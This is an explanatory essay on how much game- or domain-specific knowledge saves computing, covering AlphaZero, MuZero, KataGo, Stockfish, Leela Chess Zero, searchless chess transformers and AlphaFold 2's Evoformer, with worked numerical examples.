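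### How the search chooses a move to examine

At each position s in a simulation, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = k · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

- Q(s,a) is the average score of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, seen from the side of the player choosing.
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gives to move a.
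- N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that followed move a, and Σ_b N(s,b) is the total for all the moves b available in s.
- k sets how much the search explores. The formula in the MuZero paper, by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, starts k at 1.25 and raises it very slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 simulations. In board games MuZero uses AlphaZero's constants.

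Q is high for moves that have worked well so far. U is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search visits them more often.

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations from it. The invented figures below use k = 1.25 and the square root of 100, which is 10.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
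| A | 0.5 | 70 | 0.30 | 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 / 71 = 0.09 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 10 / 25 = 0.15 | **0.40** |
| C | 0.2 | 6 | 0.00 | 1.25 × 0.2 × 10 / 7 = 0.36 | 0.36 |

Move A has the best average, but the next simulation follows B because the search has tried B less often. The simulation continues down the tree, using the same rule, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network scores. If the score is 0.50 for our player, B's average rises to (24 × 0.25 + 0.50) / 25 = 0.26 and the search tries B again. If the score is −0.50, the average falls to 0.22 and the next simulation goes to A.

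Deep Blue's minimax search passed the score of a single best line back to the root, so one badly misjudged position could decide the move. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores of many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this suits neural networks because their occasional large errors tend to cancel out in the average.

In self-play the program also mixes random noise into P at the root, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability. In a match it adds no noise and plays the move with the most visits.

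### What the network minimises

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. The second, called cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's probabilities π. In the third, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and c is a small constant (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise chance patterns in its training games.

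Continuing the example, suppose the full search visits A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times. Then π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, while the network had assigned them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The second term is −(0.25 log 0.5 + 0.70 log 0.3 + 0.05 log 0.2), or about 1.10. It would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search, so training shifts probability from A and C to B. If the network had predicted v = 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training also raises v.

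Neither formula refers to stones or pieces. Information specific to the game comes from the rules, the programmers' encoding of positions and moves, and the result z.

### AlphaZero gave up Go's symmetries

AlphaGo Zero still used Go's symmetries, which have no counterpart in chess. It trained on all eight rotated and reflected versions of each position and rotated or reflected positions at random during the search. AlphaZero does neither, and it allows for draws, which are common in chess. It also uses the same search settings in every game, whereas DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings for Go.

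The full account of AlphaZero appeared a year after the first announcement. In it, Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), report these results:

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 champion version | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo, 2017 champion program | Won 91.2% of games | 12 hours |
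| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | Won 61% of games | 13 days |

In Go, AlphaZero thus did slightly better than AlphaGo Zero, which used the board's symmetries to get eight training examples from every position. Both had trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero used 2,048. The AlphaGo Zero it played was also weaker than the version trained for 40 days. The result shows that a program can do without the symmetries, but not that it can do so without extra computing. KataGo, a later Go program, again included some built-in knowledge of Go to save computing.

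AlphaZero's training times were short only because it used so much hardware. It ran 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate self-play games and 16 second-generation TPUs to train the network. If all 5,000 ran throughout, the nine hours of chess training used 45,000 TPU-hours, equivalent to about five years on one chip. On the same assumption, Go training used the equivalent of about 178 years on one chip.

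In a match, AlphaZero needed only 4 TPUs and a 44-core CPU. It examined 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 60 million. Silver and colleagues compare this selective search to the way people consider a few promising lines. The search still took a lot of computation, because running a large network on one position requires far more arithmetic than Stockfish's hand-written evaluation did.

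### Complaints about the first match

After AlphaZero's 100-game match against Stockfish in December 2017, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions in a statement that Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed in full for the website Chess.com:

- Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its routines for spending extra time at critical moments.
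- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran on 64 processor threads, far more than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions already examined, was much too small for that many threads.

Other critics pointed out that Stockfish had played without its usual opening book and tables of solved endgames, according to Chess for All Ages (2018).

The 1,000-game match in the 2018 paper met most of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* reported that Stockfish ran on 44 threads, one for each core, with endgame tables and 32 gigabytes of hash memory instead of 1. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish, against Stockfish with a strong opening book, and in games that started from the opening positions used in the 2016 computer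 championship.

Romstad had correctly predicted many more draws under normal conditions; they rose from 72% to 84%. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero's lead shrank by about half, from 100 points to 52, though ChessBase described the two results as roughly the same. AlphaZero was still clearly stronger than that version of Stockfish. Stockfish had gained 150 Elo by version 11, which might well have been enough to beat the AlphaZero of 2018, but the two never met in a published match.

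The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero was using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. He was right about the training, but AlphaZero played the match on a single machine. A rematch couldn't settle the complaint, because AlphaZero is designed for TPUs and Stockfish cannot use them, which leaves no neutral hardware. The best available answer is a test in which AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

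### What AlphaZero was still given

Silver and colleagues listed the domain knowledge left in AlphaZero in their first paper on it:

- **The rules.** The search uses them to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.
- **Inputs shaped like the board.** The chess network's 119 layers of input consist of 14 for each of the last eight positions (12 for the pieces and 2 for repetitions), plus 7 for such matters as castling rights and the count of moves without progress.
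- **A move encoding.** For each of the 64 squares, the chess network has 73 outputs for moving a piece away from it: 56 for straight and diagonal moves, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen.
- **Noise scaled to the game.** The setting is 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in line with the typical number of legal moves.
- **A maximum game length.** Chess and shogi games that ran too long counted as draws.

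The 2018 paper adds that the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, also differed between games. The original list omits the tree search itself, presumably because the team considered it a general method.

Some of these choices mattered little. When the team replaced the chess and shogi move encodings with a plain list of all moves, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

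### Is that a blank slate?

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which treats what a mind or machine can do as the product of its built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

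By that standard, AlphaZero has a great deal built in. Programmers wrote the tree search instead of having the program learn it. They also chose convolution, supplied the rules and decided how to represent the board. Even leaving out board rotations took human knowledge, because somebody had to know that they make sense in Go but not in chess.

Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. That system was given no rules, no special representation of any game and no tree search. Marcus assumes that it would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo's successors owe part of their strength to their additional structure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and not reported the failure, but he had no evidence.

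The inference still looks sound, at least for tree search. In AlphaGo Zero's own tests, the network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds. The network alone was far weaker than the best programs. Still, it was nearly as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, rated 3,144, which is remarkable for a program that doesn't look ahead.

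The reply is that this structure is shared across games. Silver and colleagues cite one algorithm's success in chess, shogi and Go as evidence that it contains no domain-specific knowledge. Tree search helps in all three games, so it can't be the source of the program's knowledge of a bishop's value. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish using convolution, even though convolution suits chess rather badly. Sutton counts search as a general method, so keeping it is consistent with the bitter lesson.

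Much of the disagreement between Marcus and DeepMind comes from counting different things. Marcus counts everything the program does not learn, and he is right that it adds up to a lot. DeepMind's claim is about knowledge of particular games. The program's remaining built-in knowledge of this kind is mainly the rules and encodings, which somebody has to write anew for each game but which are tiny compared with Deep Blue's 8,000 features.

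Marcus's objection to the choice of games is stronger. Chess, shogi and Go all have two players, no chance and no hidden information, so success in all three is weak evidence that the method is general. He expected DeepMind to need a broader set of built-in machinery to handle both board games and video games than either of its systems had used.

### MuZero learned its own model of the game

MuZero put that expectation to the test in late 2019. It plays chess, shogi, Go and 57 Atari games, and its search does not use the rules. Instead, the network has three parts:

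- h turns the recent positions or screen images into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*.
- g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored.
- f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies its representation function h once and its dynamics function g three times, without working out the resulting board positions. In training, it follows five moves of a recorded game in this way. At each step, the loss compares the predicted move probabilities with those from the search, the predicted value with the game's result, and the predicted points with the points scored. The hidden states only have to lead to good predictions, so they need not resemble a board.

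According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game in three ways, and MuZero replaced all three with the learned functions g and f. First, AlphaZero used the rules to compute the next position. Second, it used them to exclude illegal moves, whereas MuZero's network soon learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. Third, it used them to stop searching when the game was over. MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game, but the network is trained to keep predicting the same result there.

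MuZero still depended partly on the rules. They governed the real games it learned from, and the program had access to the legal moves in the current position, though not in the future positions it considered during search.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go with a smaller network. Although MuZero searched with a learned model of Go and AlphaZero with the actual rules, MuZero kept pace in searches of up to ten seconds a move, a hundred times as long as those in training. On Atari, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, and it outscored R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. DeepMind changed some settings between board games and Atari, such as the number of simulations per move, which was 800 in board games and 50 in Atari.

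Marcus's expectation was only partly right. MuZero has more learning machinery than AlphaZero, including an extra part that predicts what a move will do. But it has less built-in knowledge of any particular game, which is the kind Sutton warns against.

Marcus had also thought tree search was of little value in Atari games, which reward short-term tactics. Extra search helped MuZero only slightly during play, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Search mattered more during training. When the team trained the same network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that doesn't search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

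DeepMind did not apply MuZero to games with hidden information, such as poker, and its model did not allow for chance in the effect of a move. DeepMind also trained a separate network for each game, so Marcus's earlier complaint that each version of AlphaZero was limited to a single game applied to MuZero's trained networks too.

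## How much computing game-specific knowledge saves

AlphaZero learned Go without any of AlphaGo's hand-made features, but it needed thousands of chips. More computing can thus replace built-in knowledge, and researchers can measure how much computing a piece of knowledge saves. If a program reaches a certain strength after one day of training with the knowledge and after two days without it, the knowledge halves the computing needed.

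### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

The most detailed measurements come from KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu (2020) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. Wu based it on AlphaZero's training loop, but made the loop more efficient and added back some knowledge of Go.

Wu compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. Facebook trained ELF for about two weeks on 2,000 V100 graphics processors (GPUs), equivalent to 74 years on one GPU. KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about a fiftieth as much computing. Because some programs keep their GPUs busier than others, Wu also counted the network evaluations each program used in self-play, adjusted for network size, and again got a factor of about 50.

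KataGo was also slightly stronger. When both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move, it won 239 of 400 games, a lead of about 69 Elo. It was strong enough to beat any human, although opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses could later beat it.

KataGo saved some computing by starting with a small network. Its first network had 6 blocks of layers with 96 channels each, and its last had 20 blocks with 256, the same size as ELF's. By Wu's rule of thumb, the computation needed for an evaluation grows with the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, so the first network needed about a twenty-fourth as much as the last. Wu did not measure how much training time this saved.

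### What each part of KataGo contributed

Wu did measure the effect of six other components. For each one, he trained KataGo without it for about two days, then estimated how much more training that version needed than the full program to reach the same strength.

| Component removed | Wu's classification | Training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing deep and shallow searches | General | 1.37 times |
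| Forced exploration, with corrected targets | General | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | General | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Go features and end-of-game rules | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

The general improvements work as follows:

- **Mixed searches.** A game has only one result, so learning to predict results takes many games, which favours quick searches. Learning to choose moves takes deep ones. KataGo searched deeply on a random quarter of its turns (600 simulations, later 1,000) and shallowly on the rest (100, later 200), and trained only on the positions it had searched deeply.
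- **Forced exploration.** Once the search has tried a move at the root, KataGo gives it at least √(2PN) simulations, where P is the move's probability and N is the number of simulations so far. With P = 0.02 and N = 600, that is √24, or about five. Most of these moves turn out to be bad, so KataGo subtracts the forced simulations before using the counts as a training target.
- **Global pooling.** Convolution passes information between neighbouring points. Global pooling computes averages and maximums over the whole board and feeds them back to every point.
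- **The opponent's reply.** The network also learns to predict the next move by the other side. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but learning it improves the rest of the network.

The first Go-specific component uses Go's scoring rules. At the end of a game, each player gets a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround. From a game's result, AlphaZero learns to predict only who will win, while KataGo also learns to predict the winning margin and who will own each place.

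If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, isolating the cause from results alone requires comparing many games. The ownership target produces a large error in exactly that corner, so the network needs fewer games to correct the mistake. Wu found that the ownership target still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional.

The second component is a set of extra inputs that mark groups of stones with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points; a group with none is captured), areas that are safe whatever the opponent does, and stones that can be captured in a ladder. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders by itself, but KataGo works them out with ordinary code and gives the result to its network. The measured factor also includes two small rules that end finished games sooner.

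The two groups multiply out to:

- **General improvements:** 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 = 3.56
- **Go-specific improvements:** 1.65 × 1.55 = 2.56

Together the components give a factor of 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, knowledge of Go accounts for a little over two-fifths of it. The calculation assumes that the components work independently. Wu's tests can't confirm this because he removed the components one at a time.

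A factor of about 5.5 remains between 9.1 and 50. Wu thinks longer tests would have accounted for more of it, because several components were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and programming.

The boundary between the groups is also debatable. Wu draws a general rule from the ownership target, which is that when a result is made up of parts, the network should be trained to predict the parts too. If this rule counts as a general method, only the factor of 1.55 is due to knowledge of Go. But someone still has to identify the parts in each new game.

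### Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero

The two programs that dominated computer chess until 2026 use different mixes of built-in knowledge and computing. Stockfish combines a small learned evaluation (the NNUE network) with an alpha-beta search full of rules that people invented. One rule, null-move pruning, tests what happens if a player skips a turn. If the position is still too good for the opponent to allow, a real move would probably be even better, so Stockfish stops searching that line. Another rule reduces the search depth for the moves that look least promising. Both rules can cause errors, but they save so much computing that Stockfish plays better overall.

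Stockfish 18 also uses a refined form of correction history, which adjusts the network's scores using patterns found earlier in the same search. On the fastest hardware, this version examines more than 500 million positions a second.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stockfish's developers use Fishtest to decide which rules to keep, trying more than 10,000 possible improvements a year on thousands of processor cores. Together, these changes meant that Stockfish 17 (2024) could analyse a game at least six times as fast as Stockfish 14 (2021) with roughly the same quality. That speedup includes the effect of improvements to the network as well as to the search.

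Leela Chess Zero still uses the same kind of search as AlphaZero, but its developers have replaced the convolutional network with a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. *Chessformer* describes how they adapted attention to chess.

Transformers for text often treat nearby items as more closely related. Like convolution, this suits chess badly because some pieces can cross the whole board in one move. Leela's network therefore summarises the whole position in a short vector and uses it to compute a number for each of the 64 × 64 pairs of squares, which it adds to the usual query-key scores. Nobody programs the pieces' moves into the network, but in one part of it, after training, these numbers follow many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king moves near the end.

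Monroe and colleagues tested this on small networks that chose moves without searching. A chess-adapted network with 4 million weights was 83 Elo stronger than a network of similar size that encoded position in a standard way. A smaller adapted network matched the standard one with about 60% of the computing.

With equal thinking time, the full program was 105 to 112 Elo stronger using a transformer with 191 million weights than using a convolutional network of about the same size. Most of that gain may be unrelated to chess knowledge, because the transformer also uses attention, a more general design than convolution.

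Stockfish has usually beaten Leela. It won the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship 57.5–42.5, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*. That score corresponds to a lead of about 53 Elo points. Chessdom also reports that Stockfish beat Leela in the championship's cup final in January 2026, with 7 wins, 3 losses and 12 draws. In the main event that spring, a newcomer, Reckless, took Leela's usual place in the final and lost to Stockfish 59–41.

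But Leela is not far behind. With the new kind of network, it won one of the championship's cups and two of its Swiss tournaments. According to a forum discussion, *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026), Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 qualifying division, though over only a few games.

These results can't show how much computing a given amount of game-specific knowledge saves. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on GPUs, so there is no neutral hardware for comparing them, which was also a problem in the AlphaZero match. Stockfish's network also learns from Leela's evaluations, so Stockfish's strength partly comes from Leela's self-play.

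### Chess without search

A large enough network might make search unnecessary. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

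They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict the scores. The input is a position written as text, together with one possible move. The output is a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the best expected score.

The largest network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest the gap arises because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups rarely play each other and so have poorly matched ratings, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

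They also ran a tournament that shows what search adds:

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's transformer | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2,711 |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela use their networks to score the position after each legal move, then play the move with the best score. Adding a search of 400 simulations raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. DeepMind's transformer remained 412 points below the version of Stockfish that produced its training data.

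The transformer also needed some help to finish its games. It receives only the current position, so the team added code to recognise a draw by repetition. In easily won positions it could switch between winning plans without ever giving checkmate, so the team had Stockfish choose among its five best moves whenever all five seemed more than 99% certain to win.

Like Stockfish's own network, the transformer learned to predict the results of earlier searches, so this experiment moved most of the search from play to training. A method like this needs a strong program to copy, and Ruoss and colleagues think it is unlikely to surpass that program by much.

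Without search, Leela's new network plays better than DeepMind's largest transformer and needs far less computing. Monroe and colleagues rated it at 2,374 Elo when it played its most probable move, using 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. DeepMind's transformer was rated at 2,299 and used 427 billion operations, about 56 times as many. Most of that difference arises because DeepMind's network has to run once per legal move. When Leela's network also scored every legal move, it reached 2,466 with 152 billion operations. DeepMind's network used 2.8 times as many and was rated 167 Elo lower. The networks also learned from different data, so even this smaller saving is not all due to the chess-adapted design.

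### Self-play chess for $43

KataGo achieved its savings in Go, but Wu expected four of the six components to work outside Go too. Braun (2026) tried several of them in chess in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*. The paper describes an AlphaZero-style program, with a network of only 6.3 million weights, that was trained from random weights for 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs, which cost $43.20 to rent.

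The program was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less. The ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13, which could examine only a fixed number of positions. The program's higher rating was still about 400 points below the top of that scale.

Braun kept several of KataGo's techniques: starting with a small network and switching to a larger one, global pooling, forced exploration and predicting the next player's move. The evidence that each one helps is weaker than Wu's, because Braun mostly used short tests and did not measure how much each technique added to the program's final strength. For example, global pooling seemed to speed up learning but made no clear difference to final strength.

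Mixing deep and shallow searches did not work in chess. Playing most moves quickly yields many more results to learn from in Go, where games are long, but chess games are shorter and the program was already learning to predict results well. Braun's version used 43% of its search effort on shallow searches but did not include the positions they covered as main training examples. The shallow searches also left the GPUs partly idle while the remaining deep searches finished.

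Mixing searches involves no rule or fact about Go, but it still depends on how long a game of Go lasts. Without its factor of 1.37, the general improvements in Wu's table of KataGo's techniques multiply out to 2.6, about the same as the Go-specific ones.

Some chess knowledge helped at this scale. Every chess move takes a piece from one square to another, and Braun built that into the network's output, as Leela's developers had done. The new output stage had about 50,000 weights instead of 484,000 and predicted moves more accurately. Leela's chess-adapted attention also predicted slightly better than convolution, but it ran more slowly and used more memory, so Braun kept convolution.

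Another attempt to save computing damaged training. An earlier version of the program searched less near the end of long games and left those positions out of the main training data. It then often failed to finish games it was winning. At worst, about 30% of games reached the length limit, and unreliable estimates of their results affected more than a third of new training positions.

### Brooks's reply to Sutton

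The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within about a week. His *A Better Lesson* (2019) mainly argues that AI still relies on human ingenuity, which now goes into training methods, data sets and network designs such as convolution. Brooks also objects that computing takes money and energy, and he wants researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including the human work.

The game programs support the first argument. Wu designed training targets, Leela's developers redesigned attention, and Stockfish's developers keep inventing search rules and inputs. But KataGo doesn't fit Brooks's further claim that putting the work into training data builds in just as much knowledge as programming it directly. Deep Blue's builders had to decide what a rook on an open file was worth, and they could be wrong. Wu's ownership target only restates how the rules count the score, and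 the network still has to learn how to win points.

Brooks's argument about cost has held up less well in games. He feared that learning everything would make AI research too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, and ELF, which used 2,000 GPUs, was a good example. But KataGo later needed fewer than 30, and Braun's final run cost $43.20, not counting the experiments Braun needed to find the recipe. Better design caused much of the fall in cost, which supports Brooks's point that ingenuity matters.

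How much the saved computing is worth depends on how fast computing gets cheaper. KataGo's Go-specific knowledge reduces the computing needed by a factor of 2.56. If the price of computing halves every two years, waiting 2.7 years saves as much money. Brooks cites computer architects who report that the time for computation on a single chip to double is growing from one year to twenty. If the price took twenty years to halve, the wait would be 27 years. Single-chip progress is a pessimistic guide, though, because researchers can also use more chips or more specialised ones.

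Waiting for faster hardware also doesn't help against a rival who has the same hardware and uses the knowledge too. Sutton answers that the benefit of built-in knowledge levels off as computing grows. Wu's two-day tests are too short to show whether that happens in Go, but the ownership target still helped at the end of them. In chess, the value of knowledge can increase with scale. Convolution was still the better use of computing in Braun's network, but Leela's developers use chess-adapted attention in a network 30 times the size.

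## AlphaFold 2 and the structure built into its Evoformer

Game programs can generate more training data by playing more games, but reliable examples of protein structures come from laboratories that can spend months or years on one structure. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held about 175,000 entries when Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) reviewed AlphaFold 2 in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. AlphaZero, by comparison, learned chess from 44 million games. DeepMind made up for some of this shortage by building knowledge of evolution, geometry and chemistry into AlphaFold 2.

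### Amino acids that change together

Most proteins have relatives in other species, descended from a common ancestor. As these proteins evolve, their shapes change much less than their amino acid sequences. *AlphaFold 2 is here* (Outeiral, 2021) shows four versions of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. They look almost the same, although one shares only about 25% of its amino acids with the human version.

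The differences between relatives also contain hints about the shape. Suppose a negatively charged glutamate touches a positively charged lysine, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation replaces the glutamate with a positive amino acid, the two repel and the protein may not fold. A second mutation that replaces the lysine with a negative amino acid restores the attraction. Amino acids that touch therefore tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain.

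To find such pairs, researchers line up related sequences in a *multiple sequence alignment* (MSA), where matching positions share a column. In the invented example below, each letter stands for an amino acid, with E for glutamate and K for lysine.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target protein | A | **E** | L | G | V | T | **K** | S |
| Relative 1 | A | **E** | L | G | I | T | **K** | S |
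| Relative 2 | S | **E** | V | G | V | T | **K** | A |
| Relative 3 | A | **K** | L | G | I | T | **E** | S |
| Relative 4 | S | **K** | V | G | V | S | **E** | S |
| Relative 5 | A | **K** | L | G | I | T | **E** | A |

Columns 2 and 7 each contain three E's and three K's. If they varied independently, the combinations E–K, K–E, E–E and K–K would each appear in about a quarter of the sequences. Only E–K and K–E occur, so positions 2 and 7 may well touch. Column 5 varies just as much, but V and I each occur with both E and K in column 2, so there is little sign of a link between those columns. Column 4 never changes, so it provides no evidence about which positions touch position 4.

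Six sequences are far too few to rule out coincidence, and even a strong correlation doesn't prove contact. Two positions may change together because both touch a third or, as Shaw (2026) notes in lecture slides on AlphaFold 2, because both bind the same outside molecule. In the 2010s, researchers dealt with some of these problems using Potts models, which come from statistical physics and help separate direct links from indirect ones. A Potts model is the least structured probability distribution over sequences that reproduces the observed pair frequencies.

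### The pipeline that AlphaFold 2 replaced

Before AlphaFold 2, the best systems worked in stages. In the first AlphaFold, from 2018, programs computed co-evolution statistics from an alignment. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* describes the next stage, a convolutional network of 220 blocks that turned these statistics into a *distogram*, which gives the probability of each range of distances for every pair of amino acids. A separate procedure then searched for a three-dimensional structure that fitted the distances.

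Bouatta and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this arrangement. The predicted distances could contradict each other, so the last stage had to produce a compromise. And because the last stage was not part of the network, training could not use errors in the final structure to improve the earlier stages.

AlphaFold 2 takes in the alignment itself and outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens. Its *end-to-end* training uses errors in the final structure to adjust the whole network together. Only the search for related sequences happens outside the network.

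That search uses standard programs and very large databases. DeepMind's collaborators built one of these databases, the Big Fantastic Database, from 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper describing AlphaFold 2, reports tests with databases removed. Average accuracy on the proteins from CASP14, the 2020 round, fell by 0.4 GDT points without the Big Fantastic Database, by 0.7 without a second database, MGnify, and by 6.1 without both. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but it fell by more than 20 points for a few.

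A threshold in the number of aligned sequences probably explains this pattern. Accuracy falls substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but adding more beyond about 100 helps little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the alignment to find the protein's rough shape but not to refine it.

The program also searches for *templates*, measured structures of related proteins, but their influence is limited. For one CASP14 protein with 5,702 aligned sequences, the team tried to obtain a different shape by supplying different templates. The templates had little effect until the team removed the alignment.

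### Two tables that update each other

The first and larger part of the network is the *Evoformer*, a stack of 48 blocks with the same design but different weights. It works on two tables. The sequence table has a row for each aligned sequence and a column for each position in the target protein. The *pair representation* has an entry for every pair of positions, or 90,000 entries for a protein of 300 amino acids. Each entry is a vector of 128 numbers, and training determines what they mean.

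In the published version, each block carries out these steps:

1. **Attention along rows.** Positions within a sequence exchange information. The pair table adds a number to each query-key score, so pairs that it marks as related can exchange more.
2. **Attention down columns.** Different sequences exchange information about the same position.
3. **Sequences to pairs.** The block updates the pair table from the sequence table, using an operation called the outer product mean.
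4. **Triangle updates.** Entries in the pair table update each other.

Small networks also process each entry separately after the attention steps in each table.

The third step resembles the search for co-varying columns. In each sequence, the network takes one vector from position i and one from position j and multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second. It then averages each product over all the sequences. Suppose one of the numbers in these vectors is −1 for E and +1 for K. For columns 2 and 7 of the example, the product is −1 in every sequence, so the average is also −1. If another number is −1 for V and +1 for I, the average for columns 2 and 5 is only 0.33. The multiplication and averaging are built in, but the network learns which properties of the amino acids to compare.

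Outeiral explains why information needs to travel both ways between the alignment and the pair table. If the alignment suggests that residues A and B touch, the pair table may imply that C and D are also close. The next block can then search the alignment for a correlation between C and D that was too weak to detect before. Earlier networks went from alignment to distances only once.

A second training task helps the Evoformer use alignments. The program hides or changes some of the amino acids in an alignment, and the network predicts the originals. The task comes from language models, which learn by filling in missing words. It encourages the network to find relationships between positions without anyone choosing a correlation formula.

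### Why the pair table needs triangles

Distances between points in space limit one another. Suppose the pair table implies that amino acid k is 5 Å from i and 6 Å from j, but that i and j are 20 Å apart. This is impossible, because the *triangle inequality* limits the distance between i and j to at most 5 + 6 = 11 Å. At least one of the three distances must be wrong, but these three alone aren't enough to tell which. In a protein of 300 amino acids, however, any of 298 others can serve as k. If the distances to most of them also imply that i and j are close together, the 20 Å is probably wrong.

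A *triangle update* lets each pair use this kind of evidence. In simplified notation, the multiplication form is

z_ij ← z_ij + g_ij ⊙ W(Σ_k a_ik ⊙ b_jk).

- z_ij is the entry for amino acids i and j.
- a_ik and b_jk are vectors that the network computes from the entries z_ik and z_jk.
- ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and Σ_k adds up the results for every amino acid k.
- W rescales the sum and applies learned weights to it.
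- g_ij is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from z_ij, that controls how much of the result to add.

Suppose, for example, that one number in a_ik is 1 when i and k are close and 0 otherwise, and that the number in the same position in b_jk does this for j and k. The sum then counts the amino acids that are close to both i and j. A high count is good evidence that i and j are near each other.

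The entry z_ij is separate from z_ji, so each block applies the multiplication twice, the second time using z_ki and z_kj. It then applies an attention form, which updates z_ij with information from the entries z_ik, weighting each one partly by the third side of the triangle, z_jk. Jumper and colleagues developed the multiplication to replace the attention with something that needs less computation. Either form alone gave accurate structures, but using both gave more accurate ones. Both forms need a lot of computation because they combine every pair with every third amino acid, which makes 27 million triangles for a protein of 300 amino acids.

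The designers decided only which entries can affect which others. The formula doesn't measure distances or rule out impossible triangles. AlQuraishi (2021), a biologist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, sees a general principle in this approach in his essay *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. His group and others had tried to enforce the triangle inequality mathematically, whereas DeepMind used it to choose how information flows through the network. As in AlphaFold 2, training determines how Stockfish's threat inputs are weighted.

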